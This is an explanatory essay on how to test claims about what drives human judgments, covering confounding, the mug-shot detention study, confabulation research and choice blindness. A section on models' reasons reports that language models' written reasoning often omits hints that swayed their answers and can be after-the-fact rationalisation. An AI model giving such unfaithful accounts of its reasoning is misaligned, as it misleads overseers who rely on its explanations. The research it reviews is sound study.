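# How to test language-model hypotheses about what drives human judgments

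## The question, the data and the usual procedure

People leave records of their judgments, such as which of two chatbot replies they preferred, which headline they clicked, or whether they sent a defendant to jail. Social scientists have long searched these records for the features that influence people's judgments. In recent years they have also given the records to large language models, which can read many examples and describe in plain English what seems to distinguish the chosen from the rejected. A language model will nearly always produce an answer, and it will usually sound sensible, but finding out whether it is right takes separate work.

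Judgment data are records that pair what people saw with the choice, rating or decision they made. A driver is a feature that, if changed, would change people's judgments.

Take an invented case. A company collects 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies to personal questions. In every pair one reply acknowledges the user's feelings and the other is neutral. Visitors pick the reply they like better, and they pick the empathetic one 620 times. A language model reads the pairs along with the picks and reports that people prefer empathy. But the empathetic reply is also the longer one in 800 of the pairs, and sorting by length gives these counts:

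| | Pairs | Visitors chose the empathetic reply | Visitors chose the longer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic reply is longer | 800 | 560 (70%) | 560 (70%) |
| Empathetic reply is shorter | 200 | 60 (30%) | 140 (70%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 700 (70%) |

The longer reply wins 70% of the time whether or not it is the empathetic one. Suppose visitors respond to length, and empathy predicts their judgments without driving them. The model's report would still be an accurate description, both of these pairs and of the next 1,000 from the same source. But it would be useless as advice, because a company that made its replies warmer without making them longer would gain nothing.

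Real data are confounded in the same way. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that the length of a reply predicts how compassionate raters find it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a comparison on 195 online medical questions in which health professionals preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. The chatbot's replies were also substantially longer than the physicians'.

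### Items, outcomes and hypotheses

The economists Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, write judgment data as items x with outcomes y. An item can be a text, a photograph or a pair of replies, and the outcome is what somebody decided about it. A hypothesis is a plain-language claim that a named, measurable feature is related to the judgment. Formally, it is a function h(x) that gives every item a number, often 1 if the item has the feature and 0 if it does not. "People like replies that feel right" is not a hypothesis in this sense, because nobody could compute h(x) from it.

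In the invented case x is a pair of replies, y is 1 when the visitor picks the left-hand reply, and h(x) is 1 when the left-hand reply is the empathetic one. If the company shuffles left and right at random, visitors pick the left-hand reply 62% of the time when it is the empathetic one and 38% of the time when it is not. The difference is 24 percentage points. Dell and Rambachan call this quantity the validity of a hypothesis:

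E[y | h(x) = 1] − E[y | h(x) = 0]

where E stands for the average. The word promises more than the formula delivers, since empathy has a validity of 24 points and no influence. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, use the more modest "empirical plausibility" for a correlation between h(x) and y, and treat causal testing as a later job.

How the outcomes were produced also matters. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, used headlines from the website Upworthy, which ran A/B tests, experiments that randomly show users different versions of something and compare the responses. The archive holds 150,816 headlines for 22,666 articles. Each user saw only one headline for an article, together with an image. Zhou and colleagues later paired the most-clicked headline with the least-clicked one,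 so no reader chose between the two. The pairs contain only headlines because the archive gives identifiers for the images but not the images themselves, so some of the difference in clicks may be due to the images rather than the wording. Random assignment shows that one combination of headline and image drew more clicks than another, but not which feature was responsible.

### Reading the numbers

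Much of the evidence comes from regressions, equations that predict the outcome from one or more features. A regression coefficient is the amount the prediction changes when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. In the invented data, a logistic regression (the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes) on empathy alone gives a coefficient of 0.49. Adding length to the equation reduces the coefficient on empathy to zero, and length gets a coefficient of 0.85. Length is a confounder, a third factor that is related to both the feature and the judgment and makes them vary together.

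LMSYS (2024) applied this remedy to real votes from Chatbot Arena, its website where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies. It added response length and counts of headers, lists and bold text to the regression that ranks the chatbots. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression to include emotional tone and emoji, and estimated a coefficient of 0.2381 for response length and 0.0290 for headers. The method controls only for confounders that researchers have measured.

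A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the one in the data if the feature and the judgment were unrelated. For 620 picks out of 1,000, it is below one in a trillion. This rules out luck as an explanation, but length could still explain the pattern.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", scores a set of predictions by the chance that a randomly drawn item with y = 1 received a higher prediction than a randomly drawn item with y = 0. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

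### Four stages from data to hypothesis

Dell and Rambachan observe that many procedures for extracting hypotheses from texts or images run through the same four stages.

1. Scoring attaches a number r(x) to each item. The simplest score is the outcome itself. Researchers usually prefer the output of a model that they have trained to predict y from x, because single decisions are noisy and because such a model can also score items that never occurred. A third option starts from an embedding, a numerical representation that places similar texts near each other, and splits it into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network built for that purpose.
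2. Contrasting sets high-scoring items against low-scoring ones. The items may be real cases from the two ends of the scale, or artificial pairs that differ in little except the score.
3. Interpretation puts the difference into words. A person or a language model looks at the contrast and names what separates the two sides.
4. Evaluation tests the named feature on held-out data, meaning data kept away from the search for hypotheses. Here the researcher computes the validity of each hypothesis, with a correction for the number of hypotheses tried.

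Evaluation can also cover the hypotheses as a set. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in judgments that the named hypotheses account for:

completeness = (performance of the hypotheses − performance of guessing) / (performance of the best available predictor − performance of guessing)

In the invented case, guessing is right 50% of the time, empathy 62% and length 70%. If no predictor can do better than 70%, the empathy hypothesis achieves 12 of the 20 percentage points available above guessing, a score of 60%. A hypothesis can therefore look more than half complete even when the feature it names influences nobody.

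Dell and Rambachan argue that held-out data can test a hypothesis regardless of how it arose, provided the search for hypotheses never used the test set. This is correct for claims about prediction, though they caution that a language model's training data may have included the test set. The argument does not extend to claims about what drives judgments, because new pairs from the same source have the same correlation between empathy and length.

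A language model can do several jobs in this procedure, and it can fail at each separately. It can propose hypotheses from examples, as in the work of Zhou and colleagues, whose program gives a model labelled cases and prompts it for rules that would predict the labels. It can name a contrast that other software has prepared. It can also serve as an annotator model, marking whether each item has the feature that a hypothesis names. Dell and Rambachan's companion lecture *Measurement in the Age of AI* (2026) treats this conversion of text, images and sound into variables as a subject in itself, since it can often be done cheaply at massive scale. A model can also act as a judge. Zhou and colleagues have one decide which hypotheses are relevant to a given case before any are used in the prediction. Readers of a claim that "a language model found" a driver need to know which of these jobs the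 model did.

Dell and Rambachan describe an example of the naming job, a 2026 study by Jason Baron and colleagues of child protective services in Michigan, where investigators decide whether to open a case against a family and write notes on what they find. A predictor scored each note by how likely the investigator was to open a case. The researchers then grouped cases with the same risk according to the administrative file and, within each group, contrasted the highest-scoring notes with the lowest-scoring ones, so that the differences reflected the text of the notes and not the file. A language model read the contrasts and named five themes, including corroborated injury and evidence that the home was adequate. On held-out cases, the five themes captured about 84% of the predictive signal in the notes.

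### Judges and mug shots

Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of pretrial detention is the best-known worked example of the whole procedure, though people rather than a language model did the naming. Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. The study began with 81,166 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between January 2017 and January 2020. The data included the charge, the prior record, the booking photograph and the judge's decision. After dropping unusable cases, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained their models on 22,696 arrests and reported results on another 9,604. They set aside a further 19,009 until the journal had accepted the article, and the main findings also held in those cases. They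 split the data by person rather than by arrest so that the same face would not appear in more than one set.

For the scoring stage they trained one model on the file (charge, record, age, sex) and a neural network on only the pixels of the mug shot. Together the two predicted the judge's decision with an AUC of 0.780, and the photograph alone reached 0.625. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the photograph accounts for 0.125 of the 0.280 improvement over chance, or 44.6% of the predictable part. By R², the share of variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, its share is nearer 27%. Both figures include some overlap with the file, since sex and age show in a face. The size of the effect still surprised people. Judges detained 23.3% of defendants overall, and they detained the quarter whose photographs scored highest 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter whose photographs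 scored lowest. By comparison, the gap between people arrested for violent and for nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points.

To check whether the network was only using facial features that psychologists already knew about, Ludwig and Mullainathan had raters score the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, and paid other people to guess whom the judge would detain. These ratings and guesses, together with sex, age and race, explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. Dell and Rambachan describe the same result as known facial features leaving roughly 78% of the predictive signal unexplained.

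That figure is a share of the variation in the network's output, not in the judges' decisions, and some of it could be the network's own error. For the actual decisions, the network's prediction had an R² of 0.033, compared with 0.016 for the known features together. It explained about twice as much of the variation, but both explained little. Adding the known features and the human guesses to the same regression reduced the coefficient on the network's prediction only from 0.70 to 0.62. Something in the photographs that had not yet been identified was predicting detention.

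Contrasting real photographs would not have helped much. Two mug shots with different scores also differ in age, hair, lighting and a good deal else, and a viewer in search of *the* difference will find several. Ludwig and Mullainathan instead made artificial pairs with a generative adversarial network. This method trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real photographs, until the generator can turn a list of numbers z into a plausible face g(z). Starting from one such face, they took many small steps of the form

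z′ = z + η∇r(g(z))

Here r is the predicted chance of detention, the gradient ∇r points in the direction that raises it fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Changing the pixels directly would soon produce an image that is no longer a face, whereas changing z keeps every image realistic. Morphed versions of one face could range in predicted detention risk from 13% to 41%. As a check, the researchers first morphed faces along predicted age. Viewers picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions concerned age or hair colour.

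They then showed 50 detention pairs to each of 54 online participants, who guessed which face carried the higher risk, earned money for correct guesses and saw the right answer after each one. The participants began near chance and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. People who did the same task with real mug shots reached 51.4%. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% of the participants mentioned how well-groomed the defendant looked. The researchers then trained a new predictor on cases matched for grooming, made new morphs and showed them to 52 people. This time about 22% of the comments described a wide or heavy face. Ludwig and Mullainathan left the naming to participants because they worried that an inventive researcher could read anything into the morphs, as with ink blots. They took agreement among strangers as evidence against that.

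Evaluation needed h(x) for real photographs, so 343 other raters scored them for grooming on a nine-point scale. Single ratings were noisy: two raters looking at the same photograph correlated at only 0.14, and the study averaged about eleven ratings for each photograph in the set of 9,604. On those averages, judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. They detained the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced. Adding both features to the known ones raised the explained share of the network's predictions from 22% to 27%. Most of what the network picked up remains nameless. (The 84% in the child-protection study is not a fair comparison, because it measures how well the themes predict the decision itself, on the AUC scale.)

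The morphs cannot show whether grooming drives detention or only predicts it. They look like experiments, but they measure only how the network's prediction changes when a face is altered, and no judge ever saw the altered faces. The regressions on real decisions are more informative. One extra point of heavy-facedness goes with a detention rate 2.3 percentage points lower, or 2.2 points lower after controlling for grooming, the known features and the human guesses. For grooming, the difference falls from 2.0 points to 1.0 with controls, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1. Heavy-facedness is therefore the more robust predictor, though more people noticed grooming.

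Ludwig and Mullainathan also controlled for signs of drug use, mental illness and poverty, and both grooming and face shape remained correlated with detention. In a small laboratory experiment, they randomly varied these two features, and online participants playing the judge were more likely to detain people who were less groomed or less heavy-faced. The participants were not judges and their decisions did not send anyone to jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that only a field experiment could establish whether the features influence real judges.

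## Confabulation and after-the-fact reasons

A person can give a fluent and honest account of a choice and still be wrong about what caused it, and psychologists have spent decades working out when this happens. People usually explain their choices without difficulty, and language models will do it on anybody's behalf. Ludwig and Mullainathan needed a neural network, artificial faces and several hundred raters to name two features that predict detention. Asking the judges for their reasons would have been much quicker, but the judges could have been wrong about what drove their decisions.

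### What counts as confabulation

Confabulation is making up a false account of what caused a judgment while sincerely believing it. Post-hoc rationalisation is composing reasons after learning the outcome, to make it look sensible. The two often occur together, but a press officer who writes a justification for a decision her employer has already made is rationalising without confabulating, because she knows she is composing the reasons after the fact.

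Suppose a visitor in the invented chatbot comparison picks a reply because it is longer, but says she picked it because it was kinder. If she believes this, she is confabulating. If she knows she went by length but wants to sound sensitive, she is lying. If she has mixed up two pairs and is describing the wrong one, she has made an ordinary memory error. When people say a language model hallucinates, they usually mean that it makes a false statement about the world or about a text, such as citing a quotation that appears in neither reply. Rereading the replies would expose that error but not the visitor's confabulation, because the reply she picked really was kinder and only her claim about why she picked it is false.

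A rationaliser is a system that can produce plausible reasons for a choice without tracking what caused it. The definition doesn't depend on what the system believes, if anything, so we can use the term without settling the hard question of whether a language model can be sincere.

A made-up reason can also happen to be true. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) imagine asking someone why he enjoyed a party. He replies that he liked the people there. They suspect that, instead of looking inward, he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found a good answer, and checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. If the company really was the cause, his account is true and so is not confabulation, but he would have said the same if the cause had been the music. A correct reason is therefore weak evidence that the speaker detected the cause. It would be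 better evidence if his account changed when the cause did.

### Stockings, a power saw and a job applicant

In the best-known study that Nisbett and Wilson report, 52 passers-by in a shop took what looked like a consumer survey and said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence choices through the smell of the stockings.

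The case is strong because no real difference in quality could have produced the choices. It also has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson concede. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several influences, so a shopper who named something else could have been partly right.

The same difficulty affects another of their experiments, in which 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mother used Tide. But half of those who gave a target answer would presumably have given it anyway, and some of their explanations may have been correct. The experiment shows that the group's reasons left out a real influence,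 but not which individuals were mistaken.

People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson admit that their own predictions were no better. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant turned out to have one.

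They argue that people asked about a cause use shared theories to judge how plausible it is, rather than consulting a memory of the mental process. For example, noise from a power saw seems a plausible reason for disliking a film, but the position of stockings on a table doesn't seem a plausible reason for liking them.

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts about her: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how far each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the influence of each fact from a one-line description.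 Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation:

| Rating | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everybody knows that grades should count. But the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between their guesses and the actual effects. Both groups did badly on the other three ratings. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

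The figures are less decisive than they look because each correlation compares averages for only five facts, and an average can hide individual readers who knew what had swayed them. The "actual effects" are also differences between groups of readers, so nobody could observe the effect on any one person.

### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect confabulation in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. On three trials, the experimenter used a conjuror's trick with hidden cards to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

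After excluding two people who saw through a clumsy performance, the researchers had 354 swapped trials. Participants noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every later sign of suspicion, including photographs that participants picked out after learning about the trick, the figure was no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no significant difference. Afterwards, the researchers described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% said they would have spotted the switch.

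Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Some named features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. Those reasons cannot have caused the original choice, so these participants were clearly confabulating. Other explanations fitted the original face, as when someone holding the picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her for her smile. Many were too general to match to either face.

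Raters who did not know which explanations came from swapped trials scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference on any of the three between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. This does not establish the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, in which people make up their reasons for ordinary choices too. A participant might know exactly why she picked the first face and then, when handed another, describe what she sees. But the result does mean that, at least in this task, a confident and detailed explanation is no more likely to be true than a vague one, which matters to anyone who grades explanations by how convincing they sound.

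The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before people sampled their choice again. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applied the method to investments and pensions, summarises earlier studies as showing that many people miss such swaps even after researchers account for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

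### When people's reports can be trusted

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered Nisbett and Wilson with a theory of how people produce verbal reports. People can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, but not the steps of a process that practice has made automatic, because only its result reaches attention. When asked about something that was never in memory, they infer an answer.

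To get a usable report, the researcher should ask for information the person actually attended to, ask during the task or immediately after it, and ask about a particular occasion rather than habits or hypothetical cases. Under these conditions, people can be extremely reliable. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants stated their rule before sorting each card, and their sorting matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

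Ericsson and Simon argue that most of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review broke these conditions. Some asked people how they would have reacted in different circumstances. Others in effect asked why one group had behaved differently from another, which people in the groups could not answer from memory because they had never made the comparison. Ericsson and Simon also reexamined an old experiment in which Norman Maier hinted at a puzzle's solution by setting a hanging cord swinging. Fewer than a third of people reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. But everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report it. Those who didn't had experienced the solution as a single flash.

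Maier also showed some participants a useless cue, a weight twirling on a cord, before giving them the real hint. All of them credited the useless cue and denied that the real hint had helped. Forgetting might explain why they didn't report the real hint, but not why they credited the useless cue.

The two sides agree on more of the facts than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they attended to, felt and planned, and Ericsson and Simon accept that people often cannot know their motives. Neither theory predicts that a shopper could report the effect of position. Unfortunately, researchers looking for what drives judgments are often looking for influences like this, which work without attracting attention. The choice-blindness experiment is also a problem for Ericsson and Simon's more optimistic view, because participants gave false reasons even when asked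 about one particular choice within seconds.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection to the stockings case. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. On this view, a shopper could know that she compared the pairs one after another and chose the last, without knowing that their order led her to choose it. This may answer the charge that introspection is generally untrustworthy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn what drives judgments, because drivers are causes.

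Newer experiments give stronger grounds for optimism. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers fitted computational models to each person's choices and compared the models with the reports. They found that accuracy varied a good deal but was often high. Participants did better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted and, more importantly, better than informed observers, which is the test Nisbett and Wilson said a report must pass.

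Carlson (2023) reports similar results for people's motives, except that people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. People's reports therefore seem to be good evidence about attributes they deliberately weighed, but poor evidence about influences they never noticed or would prefer not to have. The same caution applies to the reasons annotators write for their preferences.

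People can also correctly report the cue behind a judgment when that cue is a poor guide to the right answer. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people in six experiments to tell personal profiles written by humans from profiles generated by the language models GPT-2 or GPT-3. In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When asked to explain a judgment, many participants said they took first-person language or details about family as signs of a human author.

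The researchers tested these explanations by turning them into measurable features and using regressions to relate the features to the ratings and, separately, to the true authorship. Profiles with more family words or first-person pronouns did get more "human" ratings, but neither feature was significantly related to who had written the profile. Grammatical mistakes made raters slightly more likely to suspect a machine, although the machine-written profiles contained fewer of them.

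The cues that participants named did correlate with their ratings, so as a group they seem to have had some idea of what they were responding to, and this is not a case of confabulation. But the cues were poor guides to authorship. The evidence is also correlational, so a confounder could explain the link between cues and ratings. Jakesch and colleagues used people's stated reasons as hypotheses and then tested them on the judgments, which is a sensible way to treat a language model's reasons as well.

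### Models' reasons for their own answers

Researchers can test a language model's account of its own answer more cleanly than a person's, because they can rerun the model with one thing changed. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and merely plausible if it convinces a reader without doing so.

In a classic demonstration, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always "(A)", and the models began to favour "(A)" on new questions too. Across the experiments, such biasing features cut accuracy by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models almost never mentioned these features and instead justified the biased answer using the content of the question.

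Newer models write much longer reasoning before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They put hints in the prompt and, when a model changed its answer to match a hint, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%, so most of the influence went unreported. Omitting a hint is less serious than giving a false reason, though, and the arguments the model wrote may also have influenced its answer.

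Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, reviews this literature and adds that models may sometimes reach an answer before writing much of their reasoning. When that happens, the reasoning is literally post-hoc rationalisation. Other researchers have intervened on the reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it, with mixed results. Yu and colleagues (2026) concluded that rewarding a model for correct answers does not guarantee that its reasoning is causally important to the answer.

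Betley and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence. They fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks, without ever describing the tendency in words. The models could afterwards describe themselves as risk-seeking with significant accuracy. So a model's reports about itself can contain accurate information that was not stated in its training data. But these reports were about a general disposition, and they do not show that a model can identify what influenced a particular answer.

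### Explaining somebody else's choice

Even a perfectly faithful account of a model's computation would not explain why a person chose something. In Wang's example, a model's internal representation of features related to loss would not show that the person it describes was avoiding losses. A model explaining other people's choices differs from a person explaining her own in four ways, none as damaging as it may first appear.

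The model has no access to the chooser's mind, so it is probably missing something. Although the readers of the job file did no better than outsiders, later work on multi-attribute choice found that people often do know more than observers. But given thousands of records, the model can compare people who saw a long reply with people who saw a short one, which no single chooser could do from memory. It could in principle discover the position effect in the stockings data, though none of the 52 shoppers did. Its hypotheses can therefore be useful despite its lack of access, but their support must come from the records.

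A language model can also repeat textbook theories. Given a person who turned down a gamble, it can mention loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) because that is what psychologists write about gambles. Many such theories are correct, and they make language models a good source of candidate explanations. A reader who knows the literature on position effects, for example, will think of position where a shopper would not. But the theories don't show which candidate is right. In the table above, shared theories gave nearly perfect answers about intelligence and useless ones about liking, and the people applying them had no way of telling the two cases apart. Similarly, loss aversion, general dislike of risk and attention to the most striking outcome can all fit the same refusal, and knowing the theories is not enough to choose between them.

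Nisbett and Wilson's use of observers suggests a simple control. The researcher can describe the task to the model in a sentence, without showing it the records, and ask what probably drives people's choices. If the model gives the same answer after reading the records, they may have contributed nothing, though the answer could still be true.

Usually the model sees the outcome before it gives a reason. Participants in the face experiment were in a similar position when they received the wrong photograph, and most of them found reasons for it. Scientists also look at their data before they form a hypothesis, and by Dell and Rambachan's argument about held-out data, seeing the outcome is harmless as a way of getting ideas. It becomes a problem when the only evidence for a reason is that it fits a choice the model has already seen, because a rationalisation would fit just as well. Wang suggests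 withholding or swapping the outcomes to see whether the explanations stay aligned with the choices, much as the face experiment swapped the photographs.

Finally, models are often rewarded for giving plausible explanations. If human raters or another model pick the explanation that sounds best, they select for persuasiveness, and the raters in the choice-blindness experiment could not tell real reasons from invented ones by their confidence or detail. Developers can change the reward. Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write reasoning about people's choices between gambles and rewarded them for predicting those choices. Wang rightly regards this as stronger evidence than plausibility, since a prediction can fail even when the reasoning is persuasive. But a model can earn that reward with any text that leads to the right prediction, including a familiar story about loss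 aversion when the pattern has some other cause.

People rationalise too, and some defenders of language models argue that it is therefore unfair to hold the models to a higher standard. Psychologists responded to human rationalisation by working out when to believe a person's stated reasons and by checking those reasons against behaviour. Wang asks for the same treatment of explanations that models write.

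## Predicting a choice, giving a reason for it and explaining it

A model that predicts what people will choose, and gives a sensible reason for each prediction, seems to have explained the choices. Wang argues that it may not have, because predicting a choice, giving a reason for it and explaining it are different claims. In the invented chatbot comparison, the claims and the evidence for them would be:

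| Claim | Example | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Visitors will pick the left-hand reply | The model is right about new pairs |
| Rationale | "They picked it because it is kinder" | Readers find the reason clear and plausible |
| Explanation | Kindness influenced what they picked | Making a reply kinder, and changing nothing else, wins it more picks |

A system can predict choices and give plausible reasons for them but still fail to explain them. Suppose a program predicts choices from length alone, and a language model then writes a reason for each prediction, usually something about empathy. Together they would be right about 70% of choices and give reasons that most readers would accept, but the reasons about empathy would be false.

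Wang then argues that the evidence researchers usually offer shows only that a model can predict choices and give reasons for them, not that it can explain them. Accuracy on new choices shows that a model has found a pattern, but several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. A reason can be plausible, and can even help a model predict, without being true. A model that names a mechanism worth testing still deserves credit for generating a hypothesis.

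*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) shows that people's choices alone can leave open how they made them. The study used records of 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. In separate searches, a language model wrote small programs to reproduce each person's choices, using either the choices alone or the choices and the spoken thoughts. For 69.4% of participants, the best programs from the two searches belonged to different families of mechanism. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since two searches using the same choices could also produce different mechanisms. But the programs based partly on spoken thoughts also predicted held-out choices better on average, so the thoughts seem to have contained information that the choices lacked.

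### What an explanation would need

Wang concludes that a claim to explain a choice needs evidence of its own, and sets a standard with four parts.

1. The researcher states a target, meaning what the explanation is supposed to be right about. It could be how heavily people weigh losses, which rule they follow, what they look at, or how the wording of a question affects them. A rationale that mentions loss aversion, attention and social norms should not get credit for whichever of them later fits the data.
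2. The evidence rules out weaker systems that could have had the same success.
3. The test suits the target. Eye movements bear on a claim about attention. A claim about a rule needs cases in which that rule and similar ones predict different choices.
4. The conclusion stays within the task, the population and the kind of target that the researcher tested.

The weaker systems are mostly rationalisers, and Wang lists five that a study might need to rule out:

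- A bare predictor captures patterns in choices and gives no reasons.
- A predictor with a narrator makes a prediction and then puts a reason beside it.
- An outcome-conditioned generator sees the choice first and writes a reason to fit.
- A retrieval narrator repeats textbook theories or published experiments.
- A judge-optimised generator writes whatever evaluators have rewarded as plausible.

If a model that only gives reasons after the fact would do equally well in a study, the study has not shown that its own model explains anything. To check, researchers can give a second model the same choices, ask it for reasons afterward, and see whether those reasons are as convincing and as useful for prediction.

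The standard is hard to meet with existing records. Wang suggests natural experiments, agreement across datasets and negative controls (comparisons in which the supposed driver should make no difference), but accepts that purely observational work will often yield only a hypothesis. The standard also leaves a lot to judgment, because it sets no threshold for any test and researchers identify the plausible rival explanations for their own studies. A careless researcher could choose weak ones, and critics could always propose more.

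### A model trained to reason about gambles

Wang applies the standard to risky choice. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reason about a pair of gambles before predicting what people would do. Their data came from choices13k, which gives the share of people who chose each option in problems such as whether to take $27 for sure or a gamble that pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10%. They used 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing.

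The model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote twelve answers to each training problem. Each answer contained step-by-step reasoning followed by the predicted shares, and earned a reward of

1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

plus up to 0.5 for correct formatting. If 71% of people chose B and the model predicted 60%, the first part of the reward was 0.89. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like those that had beaten the average of their group. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the reasoning was true.

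Training reduced the mean squared error on the test problems from 0.0694 to 0.0148, so the typical error fell from about 26 percentage points to 12. But ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the same model to state the shares without reasoning, reached 0.0144. Since a model that gave no reasons did just as well, the reasoning model's accuracy is not evidence that its reasons are correct.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning affected the predictions at all, by swapping it between the original model and the trained one. The table gives the mean squared errors:

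| | With its own reasoning | With the other model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
| Trained model | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

The accuracy of the predictions depended almost entirely on whose reasoning the model received, which is good evidence that the gamble model did use its reasoning. This was worth checking because reasoning can come to matter less during training with similar rewards. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found this in 19 of 40 other tasks by cutting a model's reasoning short at successive points to see whether it had already settled on its answer. However, the swap removed only the final numbers from the reasoning, so a sentence such as "most people will prefer B" could have stayed in the text. The swap also shows only what influenced the model's predictions, not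 what influenced people's choices.

The reasoning became much more useful for prediction but only somewhat more plausible. Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students, judged the trained model's reasoning more reasonable than the original model's in 61.5% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. GPT-4.1 graded the answers out of 100, and its scores rose slightly early in training, levelled off and then dipped.

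The most informative tests used artificial choices whose cause the researchers knew. When they replaced the human data with choices that always maximised expected value (the average payoff), the model's reasoning soon focused on expected value. When they used random numbers instead, the model predicted 50% for everything and its reasoning became gibberish in several languages. These results count against the hypothesis that the model merely repeats theories it has already learned, because it would then have kept producing theories about gambles whatever the data.

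In a third artificial dataset, the choices depended only on each option's complexity, meaning its number of possible outcomes, with simpler options more popular. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, scoring about 0.97 out of 1. Its reasoning mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but still named other mechanisms more often, with complexity rising only from about 16th to about 6th place. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the other mechanisms stayed in the text because the prompt still presented the task as human decision-making.

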